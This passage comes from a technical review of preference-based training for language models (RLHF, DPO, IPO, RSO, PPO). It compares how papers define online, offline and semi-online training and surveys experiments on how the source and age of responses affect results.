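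The paper would therefore be consistent if its definition of "online" left out the source of the responses, which "on-policy" already covers.

### Iterative and semi-online training

"Iterative" usually means that the policy generates new responses between rounds of training. It doesn't reveal who judges them.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues use "iterative RLHF" to mean a form of online learning in which the judge compares a large batch of new responses in each round. They contrast it with "sequential" online learning, which updates the policy after every comparison. *RLHF Workflow* similarly describes online iterative learning as deploying intermediate versions of the model and asking people about the responses those versions produce.

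The recipe in *RLHF Workflow* uses a preference model instead of people to label the responses in every round, because open-source projects can rarely afford repeated human labelling. The model is trained beforehand on public datasets. The paper discloses this substitution, but it greatly reduces how much new information about human preferences each round can add. Three rounds of 20,000 pairs would provide 60,000 new human judgements if people labelled them, but none if the preference model did.

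A round can also contain a second loop. Ye, Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds, and began each by fitting a preference model to all the comparisons so far. They then trained the policy with a version of IPO that samples pairs of responses from the policy itself and compares them using the fitted model. Guo and colleagues would call this inner loop online. Ye, Xiong and colleagues treat it only as a way to calculate the best policy from existing comparisons, and use "online" for the step where the judge compares new responses.

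Even the size of a round isn't settled. A textbook from October 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describes online RLHF as an iterative procedure in which each iteration works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to one prompt.
2. The preference oracle chooses between them, and the result joins a growing dataset.
3. The reward model learns from the whole dataset, and the policy trains on the new reward model.

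Each iteration adds a single comparison. This is the arrangement that Ye, Xiong and colleagues call sequential and contrast with iterative training.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, replace the choice between online and offline with a number. Their system uses one copy of the model to generate responses and another to train. Every $s$ updates, the generating copy receives the latest weights:

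| Value of $s$ | Name | Largest delay, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online | 0 |
| 5, 10 or 100 in their experiments | Semi-online | 4, 9 or 99 |
| $\infty$ | Offline | Grows throughout training |

Online and offline training, in this sense, are the two ends of a scale set by the refresh interval $s$. The paper isn't quite consistent about where iterative DPO belongs. The introduction treats it as semi-online and cites self-rewarding models as an example, but the method description reserves "semi-online" for a setup that can refresh the weights much more often. For the first round of self-rewarding training, $s$ would be about 250.

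This scale does not depend on the labeller. At every value of $s$ in the experiments, including in offline training, the same fixed reward model scored answers to general requests and a program checked answers to maths problems.

Offline DPO means something different in Lanchantin and colleagues' paper than in the Online AI Feedback experiments. In their version, the starting model generates the responses and a reward model or a program labels them, so their comparison with online DPO uses the same labeller for both.

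### RSO: offline, or on-policy with online feedback

Liu and colleagues introduce RSO as an offline method. Guo and colleagues mark it as having both on-policy generation and online feedback.

RSO uses a ranking model to filter and label the SFT model's responses before policy training begins. This makes it off-policy and offline by the definitions in Guo and colleagues' appendix.

The conflict probably arises because RSO's filter is designed to approximate the best policy according to the ranking model. Liu and colleagues describe this sampling as closer to on-policy online RLHF. In the Paris example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of recommending Notre-Dame is 0.30 under the reference policy and 0.66 under the best policy. RSO's filter would target 0.66 from the start, so the policy would move toward the distribution of its training data as it improved, whereas with unfiltered samples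 it would move away.

So RSO's responses may resemble those of the final policy, but they don't come from the current policy. The ranking model labels newly generated responses, which may be why Guo and colleagues credit RSO with online feedback, but it labels them only once, in advance. "Offline" describes RSO better under all four definitions in the table.

### DPO: data from the reference policy, or from unrelated models

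Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as learning from fixed samples of the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues also say that preference data typically comes from the reference policy. But Guo and colleagues say that a different language model usually wrote the responses, and *RLHF Workflow* says that this model is often a powerful proprietary one such as ChatGPT.

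Both descriptions are accurate for some runs, since the DPO paper describes both practices. Researchers therefore have to report the source for each run.

Hu and colleagues formally define the training responses as coming from the reference policy, so there is no initial distribution shift. Results that rely on this assumption may not hold for a model trained on a public dataset. *RLHF Workflow* avoids the problem by giving the two responses separate source distributions, $\pi_D^1$ and $\pi_D^2$, each of which can be the starting model or any other model.

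### Does a fixed reward model make training online?

The remaining conflict, over PPO with a fixed reward model, is a substantive disagreement about what counts as the environment that an online learner keeps interacting with.

Researchers who call PPO online define the environment as whatever returns the score, which can be a reward model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is always online. Gao and colleagues also treat the reward model's output as a signal from the environment, but they say they do so for simplicity and mention studies that reject this view because a static reward model can't always represent the environment.

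Those who call PPO offline take the environment to be the judge whose preferences the policy should follow, usually people. Tajwar and colleagues classify PPO with a reward model as *offline model-based reinforcement learning*. In robotics, this means fitting a simulator to records of a robot's past movements and training the controller in it. The controller may try millions of new movements in the simulator without using the real robot. A reward model similarly simulates the judge, but it is simpler than a robot simulator because it doesn't have to predict what happens after an action.

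*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term "offline PPO" and classes methods as offline even if they generate new responses and label them with a learned reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023), RLHF is naturally an online problem because people could judge every response, but the cost of asking them turns it into an offline one.

The choice matters in practice because the theories of online and offline learning lead to opposite recommendations for handling uncertainty. Suppose two reward models fit the stored labels equally well. Both give the Notre-Dame answer a score of 1.5, but one gives 2.0 to the answer that recommends a nonexistent beach at Montmartre, while the other gives it −1.0.

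- Offline theory recommends pessimism, which means using the lowest score that is compatible with the data. The beach answer gets −1.0, so the policy avoids it.
- Online theory recommends exploration. The reward models disagree most about the beach answer, so it is the most useful one to show to the judge, who will reject it.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues develop an offline algorithm and an online one. The offline algorithm keeps every preference model that fits the data almost as well as the best one and evaluates a policy by the least favourable of them. The online algorithm selects responses for which the fitted models' predictions differ and sends them to the judge for comparison.

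Ordinary PPO does neither. It optimizes for the score from a single reward model, and if that model is the one that gives the beach answer 2.0, PPO makes the answer more probable. Exploration wouldn't help, because the only feedback would come from the same reward model. In this respect, PPO with a fixed reward model has the problems of offline learning.

These problems can be severe because the policy may move far from the stored data. *RLHF Workflow* cites a measurement by Bai and colleagues in which the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The paper concludes that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to find the best policy.

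Tajwar and colleagues describe PPO with a fixed reward model as offline learning with on-policy sampling. Those who prefer to call it "online" can reasonably object that calling both this and DPO on stored pairs "offline" hides an important difference. Tajwar and colleagues report that sampling from the current policy generally helps, even when the reward model learned only from stored data. Their terminology keeps this difference by describing sampling separately from learning.

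Defenders can also reply that hardly any training would count as online if feedback from stand-ins were excluded, because human labellers are stand-ins themselves. Crowdworkers represent future users only imperfectly, and *RLHF Workflow* defines its preference oracle as a proxy for a real human rater.

Developers can answer this objection by naming the original judge, though it is fair against vague talk about "true" preferences. In the experiments of Ye, Xiong and colleagues, the judge is a fixed preference model based on Llama 3 8B, and they use "online" for the run that queries it repeatedly. *RLHF Workflow* uses a similar model, also based on Llama 3 8B, to approximate human preferences. The two models work the same way, and one is the judge and the other a substitute only because of the researchers' stated goals.

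The case for calling PPO "offline" is stronger when the goal is to follow people's preferences, because people finish giving those preferences before the policy starts training. If the goal is to maximise the score itself, as when a program checks answers to maths problems, PPO is online on either view. Most papers use "online" in both situations, so readers can't infer from the word that anyone judged the policy's new responses.

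### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use "online" and "offline" differently. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) distinguishes online from offline RLHF by how the reward model's data is collected. It classifies the standard procedure, in which an annotator ranks the SFT model's responses before reinforcement learning begins, as offline. Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the original form of RLHF as their example of online learning, because it trains on samples from the current policy.

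The definitions differ partly by type of research. Theoretical work such as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* tends to define online by whether the judge answers new questions. Experimental work on training methods, such as that of Lanchantin and colleagues, tends to define it by how recently the policy generated the responses. There are exceptions, such as Hu and colleagues, who prove theorems but define online by where the responses come from. These papers are too few to establish which usage is most common, but they differ enough that a reader in late 2026 still has to look up each paper's definition.

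InstructGPT's PPO run, which used a fixed reward model and eight updates per batch, shows how the definitions differ. It is offline according to *SharedRep-RLHF* and online according to Hu and colleagues. On the scale of Lanchantin and colleagues, it is semi-online, with $s = 8$. It also does not fit the online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, because the reward model received no new human choices while the policy was training.

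## Experiments that change only the responses

The source of the responses matters only if changing it changes the result of training. An ideal test would train the same policy several times with the same prompts, labeller, loss and number of updates, and vary only which model wrote the responses or how long ago it wrote them. Few experiments do this, because new responses need new labels, which often come from a different labeller.

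### Sampling from the estimated best policy

RSO was an early attempt, in 2023, to choose the responses deliberately. Liu and colleagues reasoned that DPO estimates the best policy, and that the natural data for estimating a distribution are samples from it. Nobody can sample from the best policy before training it. But its formula contains only the reference policy and the reward, so a filter can turn samples from the reference policy into approximate samples from the best one:

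1. The SFT model, which is the reference policy, writes 64 responses to a prompt.
2. A ranking model, trained on human comparisons, compares each response with a baseline response. The log-odds that it wins serve as its reward $r$.
3. The filter accepts each response with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the responses it has not yet accepted.
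4. Step 3 repeats until the filter has accepted eight responses. The ranking model then labels pairs of them.

In the Paris example, the rewards are 2.0 for Notre-Dame and 0.5 for the countryside. With $\beta = 1$, the filter accepts every Notre-Dame response and $e^{-1.5} \approx 22\%$ of the countryside ones. Out of every 100 responses, the reference policy writes 30 about Notre-Dame and 70 about the countryside, so the filter keeps 30 and about 16. Notre-Dame's share is then 66%, the same as under the best policy. This calculation ignores a rule that the filter accepts each distinct text only once. With a very large $\beta$, the filter would accept everything, and with a $\beta$ near zero, it would keep only the top-scoring responses, as in Llama 2's rejection sampling. Liu and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ on summaries, and 0.5 worked best.

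They crossed three response sources with three losses: DPO's, SLiC's hinge without its imitation term, and a hinge that measures changes from the reference policy. The policy had 770 million parameters and the ranking model 11 billion. The table shows how often PaLM 2 Large preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response:

| Task and loss | Dataset's own pairs | Reference policy | Reference policy, filtered |
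|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| TL;DR, SLiC's hinge | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| TL;DR, hinge on changes | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness, SLiC's hinge | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| Helpfulness, hinge on changes | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |

Moving from the dataset's own pairs to the reference policy's responses produced the largest gains, 13 to 16 percentage points on Helpfulness. But in this step the responses come from the reference policy instead of other models, the labels come from the ranking model instead of people, and the prompts come from a different dataset. The ranking model was also much larger than the policy, so it may have learned more from the human labels than the policy could. The size difference can't fully explain the gains, because the gain on Helpfulness was still 14 points when both models had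 11 billion parameters.

The filter's effect is easier to interpret because the labeller and the prompts stay the same. The filter added between 1.4 and 2.8 points in each of the six comparisons.

Human raters agreed with the AI judge that filtering the responses helped. With DPO's loss on TL;DR, they chose the policy trained on filtered responses as the best of three 48% of the time, the one trained on the dataset's own pairs 21%, and the one trained on unfiltered responses 10%. The dataset's pairs, which are other models' summaries labeled by humans, therefore did better than the unfiltered pairs, which are the reference policy's summaries labeled by a ranking model. The AI judge had ranked these two the other way around. On Helpfulness, the raters chose the three policies 31%, 15% and 22% of the time, respectively, in line with the AI judge.

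A knockout tournament gave nearly the same benefit without the filter. When Liu and colleagues ran one among all 64 unfiltered summaries, the win rate was 71.1%, against 71.9% with the filter. Like the filter, a tournament favours high-scoring responses, because its winners appear in more pairs.

### The same responses in a different order

In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled set of experiments. They used IPO, whose loss on a pair is

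$$\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

where $s_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward, as in DPO. DPO always rewards a wider gap between winner and loser, whereas IPO aims for a gap of one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their main runs, a pair reaches that target when training has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by $e^5$, or about 150.

A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human labellers and relabelled the pairs in four datasets: summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Offline training used these pairs. In online training, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs chose between them. The policy and the smaller model each had 770 million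 parameters.

A policy may score higher simply because it has moved further from the SFT model it started from, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. In both online and offline training, quality first rose with divergence, then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. Online training generally gave better quality at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest gaps on summaries and helpfulness.

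The labeller differed here too, but in offline training's favour. The gold model, which also judged the results, labelled the offline pairs, while an imperfect copy of it labelled the online pairs. The offline results also pooled runs with many settings, while the online runs used only one. Neither difference can easily explain why online training did better.

Another possible explanation is that online training covers a wider variety of responses. In 4,000 updates of 32 pairs each, an online run trains on 128,000 new pairs written by a policy that keeps changing. To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its label from an online run and used them as an offline dataset.

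If offline training starts from the same weights as the online run and uses the saved pairs in their original order, it reproduces that run. Each update depends only on the current weights and the batch, so the weights match after every step. The loss is the same whether the policy has just generated a response or the response is read from a file. In practice, the two runs' training statistics agreed to within about 0.1% for most of training. Even small mistakes in the replay, such as one or two missing batches, made the learning curves diverge.

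Shuffling the saved pairs keeps every response and every label but changes when the policy sees them. On most of the datasets, this removed nearly all of the advantage over the original offline dataset, so better coverage alone can't explain it.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy moves steadily from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the original order, the responses always match the policy, so C makes up 10% of them at the start and 50% at the end. After shuffling, every batch contains about 40% A and 30% C. The policy is then trained on C three times as often as it generates it at the start, and on A twice as often as it generates it at the end.

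Shuffling the pairs slightly left results about the same, and results dropped only once the pairs had moved far enough from their original places. The exception was Chat Arena, where even fully shuffled data came much closer to the online result.

### Better responses and closer responses

A shuffled dataset contains many early responses, which are relatively poor, and the policy may train on them late. Tang and colleagues therefore tested whether offline training only needed better responses. They used the final policy from an online run to generate both responses in every pair, then used the gold model to label the pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, and the resulting policy remained far worse than the one that generated the data.

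They then compared pairs from different stages of an online run. Offline training worked better when each pair had one response from the SFT model and one from the policy after 800 updates than when the two responses came from the policy after 800 and after 4,000 updates. Both datasets paired responses of different quality, but only the first contained text typical of the SFT model, where training started. The first dataset still wasn't clearly better than the original one. The SFT model had learned to imitate both responses in every original pair, so those responses were already typical of it.

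These results seem to conflict with RSO, which gained by moving the data towards the best policy. A likely reason is that RSO only selects among responses written by the SFT model. A response that this model would almost never produce is unlikely to be among the 64 responses, however good it is. By contrast, after 4,000 updates the online policy can write responses that are very improbable under the model that offline training starts from.

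The results also depend on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a best-of-two loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which trains the policy to imitate only the preferred response. Online training still beat training on the original offline data on most datasets, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. For this loss, which responses the data contained mattered more than their order.

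Larger policies reduced the gap but did not close it. At 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, policies trained on shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three tasks, while those trained on the original offline data caught up more slowly. Results on Chat Arena were again less clear.

A developer might miss the problem because high accuracy on stored pairs is a poor guide to what a policy will write. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also act as a classifier, by choosing whichever response has the higher implicit reward. The offline policies chose the gold model's winner in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs. The online policies did no better than chance, yet they wrote better responses. Offline training also lowered the probability of the dataset's winning responses, though it lowered the probability of the losing ones more.

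These results are for T5 models, an older family from Google, and Tang and colleagues caution that they did not test the best models of the time. Work in 2025 found a similar gap with a newer model, but also that the responses could be many updates old.

### When the best responses are already likely

Other experiments from 2024 help explain why the size of the gap depends on the task. In the three-response example, 48% of the reference policy's pairs compare A with another response, while only 18% compare C with another response. The old data therefore contains plenty of useful comparisons if A is the best response, but few if C is.

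Tajwar and colleagues tested this idea with tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length, so that they knew exactly where the best responses lay. A reward model learned the preference from labelled pairs and then stayed fixed while PPO trained the policy. They built three versions:

| Task | Best responses | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, unlike the reference policy's | Typical of the reference policy |
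| Mode Length | Close to 203, the average length in the data | Typical of the reference policy |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% of responses cut to a much shorter length |

Every update used 64 responses, but the policy generated 64, 128, 192 or 256 at a time, so it generated new ones after every one, two, three or four updates. Each response was used in only one update, and the loss and the labeller stayed the same, so the runs differed only in how old the responses were.

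In Min Length, fresher responses led to shorter outputs and a higher true reward. PPO also raised the reward model's score faster with 64 or 128 responses at a time than with 192 or 256. In Skew Length, fresher responses helped again, and the gaps in the reward model's scores were larger. In Mode Length, where the reference policy already produced responses of about the right length, the age of the responses made no clear difference.

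A comparison of online and offline DPO showed the same pattern. Online DPO learned faster and reached a better result in Min Length and Skew Length, while all the methods did about equally well in Mode Length. This comparison is less clean because online DPO used the reward model's labels, while offline DPO used the original ones.

Most real tasks probably resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, except that labellers usually prefer longer responses rather than shorter ones. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that labellers tend to favour responses much longer than those the reference policy writes. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with two other algorithms on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, and older responses again led to a lower reward.

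They also separated the age of a response from the number of times training uses it. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, which they attribute to PPO's limit on how far one batch can move the policy. A method that only imitated the best of several responses improved with two passes but got worse with many, because it kept pulling the policy back towards the earlier version that had generated those responses.

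### How old the responses can be

Waiting for fresh responses can waste processor time, because the processors assigned to generating text may sit idle during training, and those assigned to training may sit idle during generation. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured a twelvefold difference in generation speed between a popular text-generation program and a popular training program. They proposed running generation and training at the same time on separate processors, so that the policy trains on one batch while an earlier copy writes the next. The responses are therefore always slightly out of date.

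One experiment measured the effect of training on responses from earlier versions of the policy, using a 410-million-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts. The policy generated $N$ batches of 512 responses, then received $N$ updates before generating more. Each run lasted 256 updates, so the policy generated new summaries 256 times with $N = 1$ but only four times with $N = 64$. A fixed reward model labelled every response, and a separate gold model evaluated the results.

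With PPO, $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results, and quality then fell gradually as $N$ grew. But all the runs followed the same curve of quality against KL divergence, so older responses slowed the policy's progress along the curve without lowering its quality at a given divergence. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, offline training did worse even at equal divergence. One difference between the two sets of experiments is that even the $N = 64$ run refreshed its responses several times.

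The effect of using older responses depended on the loss. PPO was the best method at $N = 1$ but got much worse as the responses aged. Online DPO was the most robust, and it was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Because DPO uses two responses per prompt and PPO uses one, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested a method that sampled two and imitated the better one. That method also got worse with older responses, which suggests that DPO's advantage comes from contrasting the two responses.

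This last result is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that imitating the better of two responses worked well on shuffled data, because their shuffled data included responses from later, better versions of the policy, which are useful to imitate. When the policy only samples less often, all its data comes from earlier versions.

Larger policies were also more tolerant. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with $N = 64$ finished close to the best result, whereas with 410 million parameters the results varied much more between runs. Making the reward model larger had no such effect.

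In real asynchronous training, the delay can be as short as one update. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that asynchronous training matched the quality of ordinary training and was about 25% faster for a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser, about 40% faster for a general chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, and about 68% faster for a small model for school maths problems.

### Refresh intervals with a newer model

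In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues tested a range of refresh intervals on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through a full round of post-training. They trained separate models on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on open-ended requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, where a fixed reward model scored the responses. As before, $s$ is the refresh interval. The first two columns of scores are percentages of maths problems solved. The other two come from benchmarks of open-ended requests, with GPT-4 models as judges:

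| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

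On maths, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing them before every update. The differences between the semi-online and online runs are within the usual noise of a little over one point on Math500. Offline DPO improved on the starting model but scored well below both.

The open-ended results are less uniform. Offline DPO was far behind on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, $s = 10$ came close to online DPO, but on Arena-Hard it was 7 points lower, a gap larger than the margin of error. Training was unstable at an interval of 100 updates with the settings used for this task. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly, but this conclusion fits the maths results better than it fits the Arena-Hard scores.

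GRPO, which always used fresh responses, did about as well as online DPO on maths. On open-ended requests, it scored 8 points lower on AlpacaEval and 4 points higher on Arena-Hard, so neither algorithm was clearly better.

On maths, the anchor also differed between the runs. In semi-online and online DPO, it moved to the latest weights whenever the generating model did, while in offline DPO it stayed at the starting model. Xu and colleagues' BPO experiments had shown that moving the anchor can produce large gains by itself, so the maths scores don't isolate the effect of the responses. On open-ended requests, the anchor stayed fixed in every DPO run. The 30-point AlpacaEval gap between offline and online DPO is therefore better evidence that newer responses help.

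In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, keeping the anchor fixed carried a greater risk of instability than moving it, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiments. With a fixed anchor, online DPO could collapse into very short answers, which were more often correct at the start of training, and its reward then fell.

Using fresh responses also doesn't prevent a model from losing abilities that the labeller never checks. Training with online DPO on only open-ended requests cut the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

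An interval of 100 updates did little harm in these maths runs, although Tajwar and colleagues saw differences between one update and four. The two experiments used different losses and models, and Noukhovitch and colleagues' results suggest that age matters less with DPO and with a larger policy. The number of updates is also a crude measure of age, because some updates change a policy much more than others.

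### Training methods designed for older responses

Later work has tried to make old responses less harmful. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a loss designed for responses from earlier copies of the policy. On Reddit summaries, it achieved a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than Noukhovitch and colleagues' online DPO. On maths, it was 1.8% more accurate than asynchronous DPO and 1.5 times as fast. It also samples more responses per prompt than comparable methods, for example 20 instead of 4, so the loss may not account for the whole gain.

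Another approach is to shorten the delay. *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that Noukhovitch and colleagues' system generates the data for one group of updates while it trains on the previous group, which makes the responses older than in conventional training. PipelineRL is designed to avoid this extra delay.

In February 2026, *Stable Asynchrony* proposed two changes to counter the noise that importance weights add to GRPO and similar algorithms as responses age. The first is to take smaller steps when the effective sample size falls. The second is to change the baseline, the value the algorithm compares each reward with, to reduce noise. With both changes, training on maths and general reasoning remained stable even when the responses were 128 updates old.

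*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), from the same month, presents a method that trains on older responses and matches or beats GRPO with fresh ones on competition maths and programming, using far fewer samples. The method also changes the loss, so the result doesn't show that old responses work as well as fresh ones for GRPO itself. But a developer who can choose the loss may not need fresh responses to match GRPO's results.

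Both of these 2026 papers concern reasoning tasks, whose answers a program can often check. The findings may not carry over to open-ended preferences, where the labeller is often a fixed reward model.

### Useful pairs from weaker models

The experiments so far compare newer responses with older ones, or the policy's responses with a dataset's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether a policy could learn from models weaker than itself. They removed from a public preference dataset every response by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, and trained two Llama models on what remained:

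| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Both Llama models' average scores over eight benchmarks fell after they imitated the weaker models' responses, but rose slightly after they learned from the same responses in pairs. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair the "delta". They argue that a policy can learn from the delta which way to improve, even if it already writes better responses than either.

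In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three headings preferred to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on each side left it close to the original, at 6.1. The policy learned which direction was preferred and moved far beyond the heading counts in the data.

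This also explains how training on such data can have unintended effects, as when Huang and Goyal's models learned to use emojis from the preferred responses. When a loss depends on the difference between two responses, the model learns from every consistent difference, whether or not it matters to the developer.

Geng and colleagues then tested the approach on the full training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 learned from responses by large models, which GPT-4o labelled at a cost of about \$10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, so they needed no judge to compare them. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks.

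The experiment changed the labeller as well as the response source, replacing GPT-4o with a rule based on model size. It also compared two datasets written mainly by other models, and neither run sampled fresh responses during training. The result is strong evidence against the idea that useful pairs must come from the current policy or a stronger model, but it doesn't show how much fresh responses would have added.

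In another test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one response in each pair and the 3B model wrote the other. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain was similar to that from pairs written entirely by weaker models, although the prompts and labelling method also differed.

*Decomposing the Delta* (April 2026), a follow-up, extended the comparison to reasoning. It trained one model on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and another on pairs from a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the preferred responses by imitation improved the starting model when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse when they came from the weaker model. With DPO, both datasets improved the starting model by similar amounts.

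## Why fresh responses can help without new judgements

Fresh responses often improve training even when a fixed reward model supplies all the new labels. This is puzzling if we trace where the information comes from:

1. People's choices go into a preference dataset, and a reward model learns from it.
2. The policy writes new responses. Whatever it knows about those people's preferences, it learned from the same dataset.
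3. The reward model scores the new responses with weights that no longer change.
4. DPO can learn from the original dataset directly, yet it often produces a worse policy.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result under tight controls in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy had the same size, started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human preferences. One run applied DPO to the dataset's pairs. In the other, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest and lowest. The two runs had the same loss, settings and number of updates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, the policy from the first run won 49.7% of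 the time and the policy from the second won 56.1%.

### What the information argument rules out

Let $P^*$ stand for the original judge's preferences, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of choices, and $S$ for everything that training computes from it: the reward model, the new responses and their scores. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, gives

$$I(P^*; S) \;\leq\; I(P^*; \mathcal{D})$$

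where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone with the dataset, the starting model and a source of random numbers could compute $S$ without asking the judge anything.

The argument fails if the reward model has another source of information, such as extra training data or a more capable starting model. In the RSO experiments, for example, the ranking model was about 14 times the size of the policy. Swamy and colleagues excluded this possibility by using the same starting model for the reward model and the policy.

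Even when the inequality applies, it limits only what there is to learn, and training methods may still differ in how well they learn it. The printed numbers in a Sudoku puzzle already determine the solution, but filling in a few more cells makes the rest easier to find. A method may also have to choose among many policies that fit the data equally well, some of which may be terrible.

### Responses that the dataset doesn't cover

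Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the advantage of fresh responses through coverage, which describes how far the data includes the responses that a policy might produce. They assume that the reference policy wrote the data. Global coverage means that there is a finite number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\leq\; C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

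One possible policy always gives the response that is least likely under the reference policy, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least one divided by that response's reference probability. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 10. If the reference policy is a language model that gives some 100-token response a probability of $e^{-100}$, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $e^{100}$.

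Partial coverage applies the same condition only to policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some number $\kappa$. The corresponding limit is $C_\kappa$. In the three-response example, setting $\kappa = 0.5$ reduces the largest possible ratio from 10 to about 5.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the training objective, the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues prove three results:

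- With global coverage, DPO's policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
- Without global coverage, DPO can return a policy with $J(\pi) = -\infty$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.
- If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, reward-model training keeps the KL divergence below $2R/\beta$. Its shortfall is then at most a constant times $C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with $\kappa = 2R/\beta$.

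The Paris example shows how DPO can fail. Suppose that the reference policy never recommends the nonexistent beach at Montmartre, so the beach appears in no preference pair:

| | Notre-Dame | Countryside | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Another policy | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.90 |

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of Notre-Dame and the countryside. The last two rows have the same ratio and therefore the same loss, even though the last policy recommends the beach 90% of the time. That policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, but we can't detect this from the stored pairs.

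Song and colleagues' proof uses a similar three-response example but makes the stricter assumption that DPO gets each response's implicit reward nearly right, not just the difference between rewards. With an error of 0.1 in both rewards, the policy can still move about a tenth of the probability from the two known answers to the beach answer.

Reward-model training avoids this because it estimates the KL penalty from responses that the policy writes. As soon as the policy recommends the beach, the penalty applies. Nobody has to judge the answer, since the penalty depends only on the answer's probabilities under the two policies.

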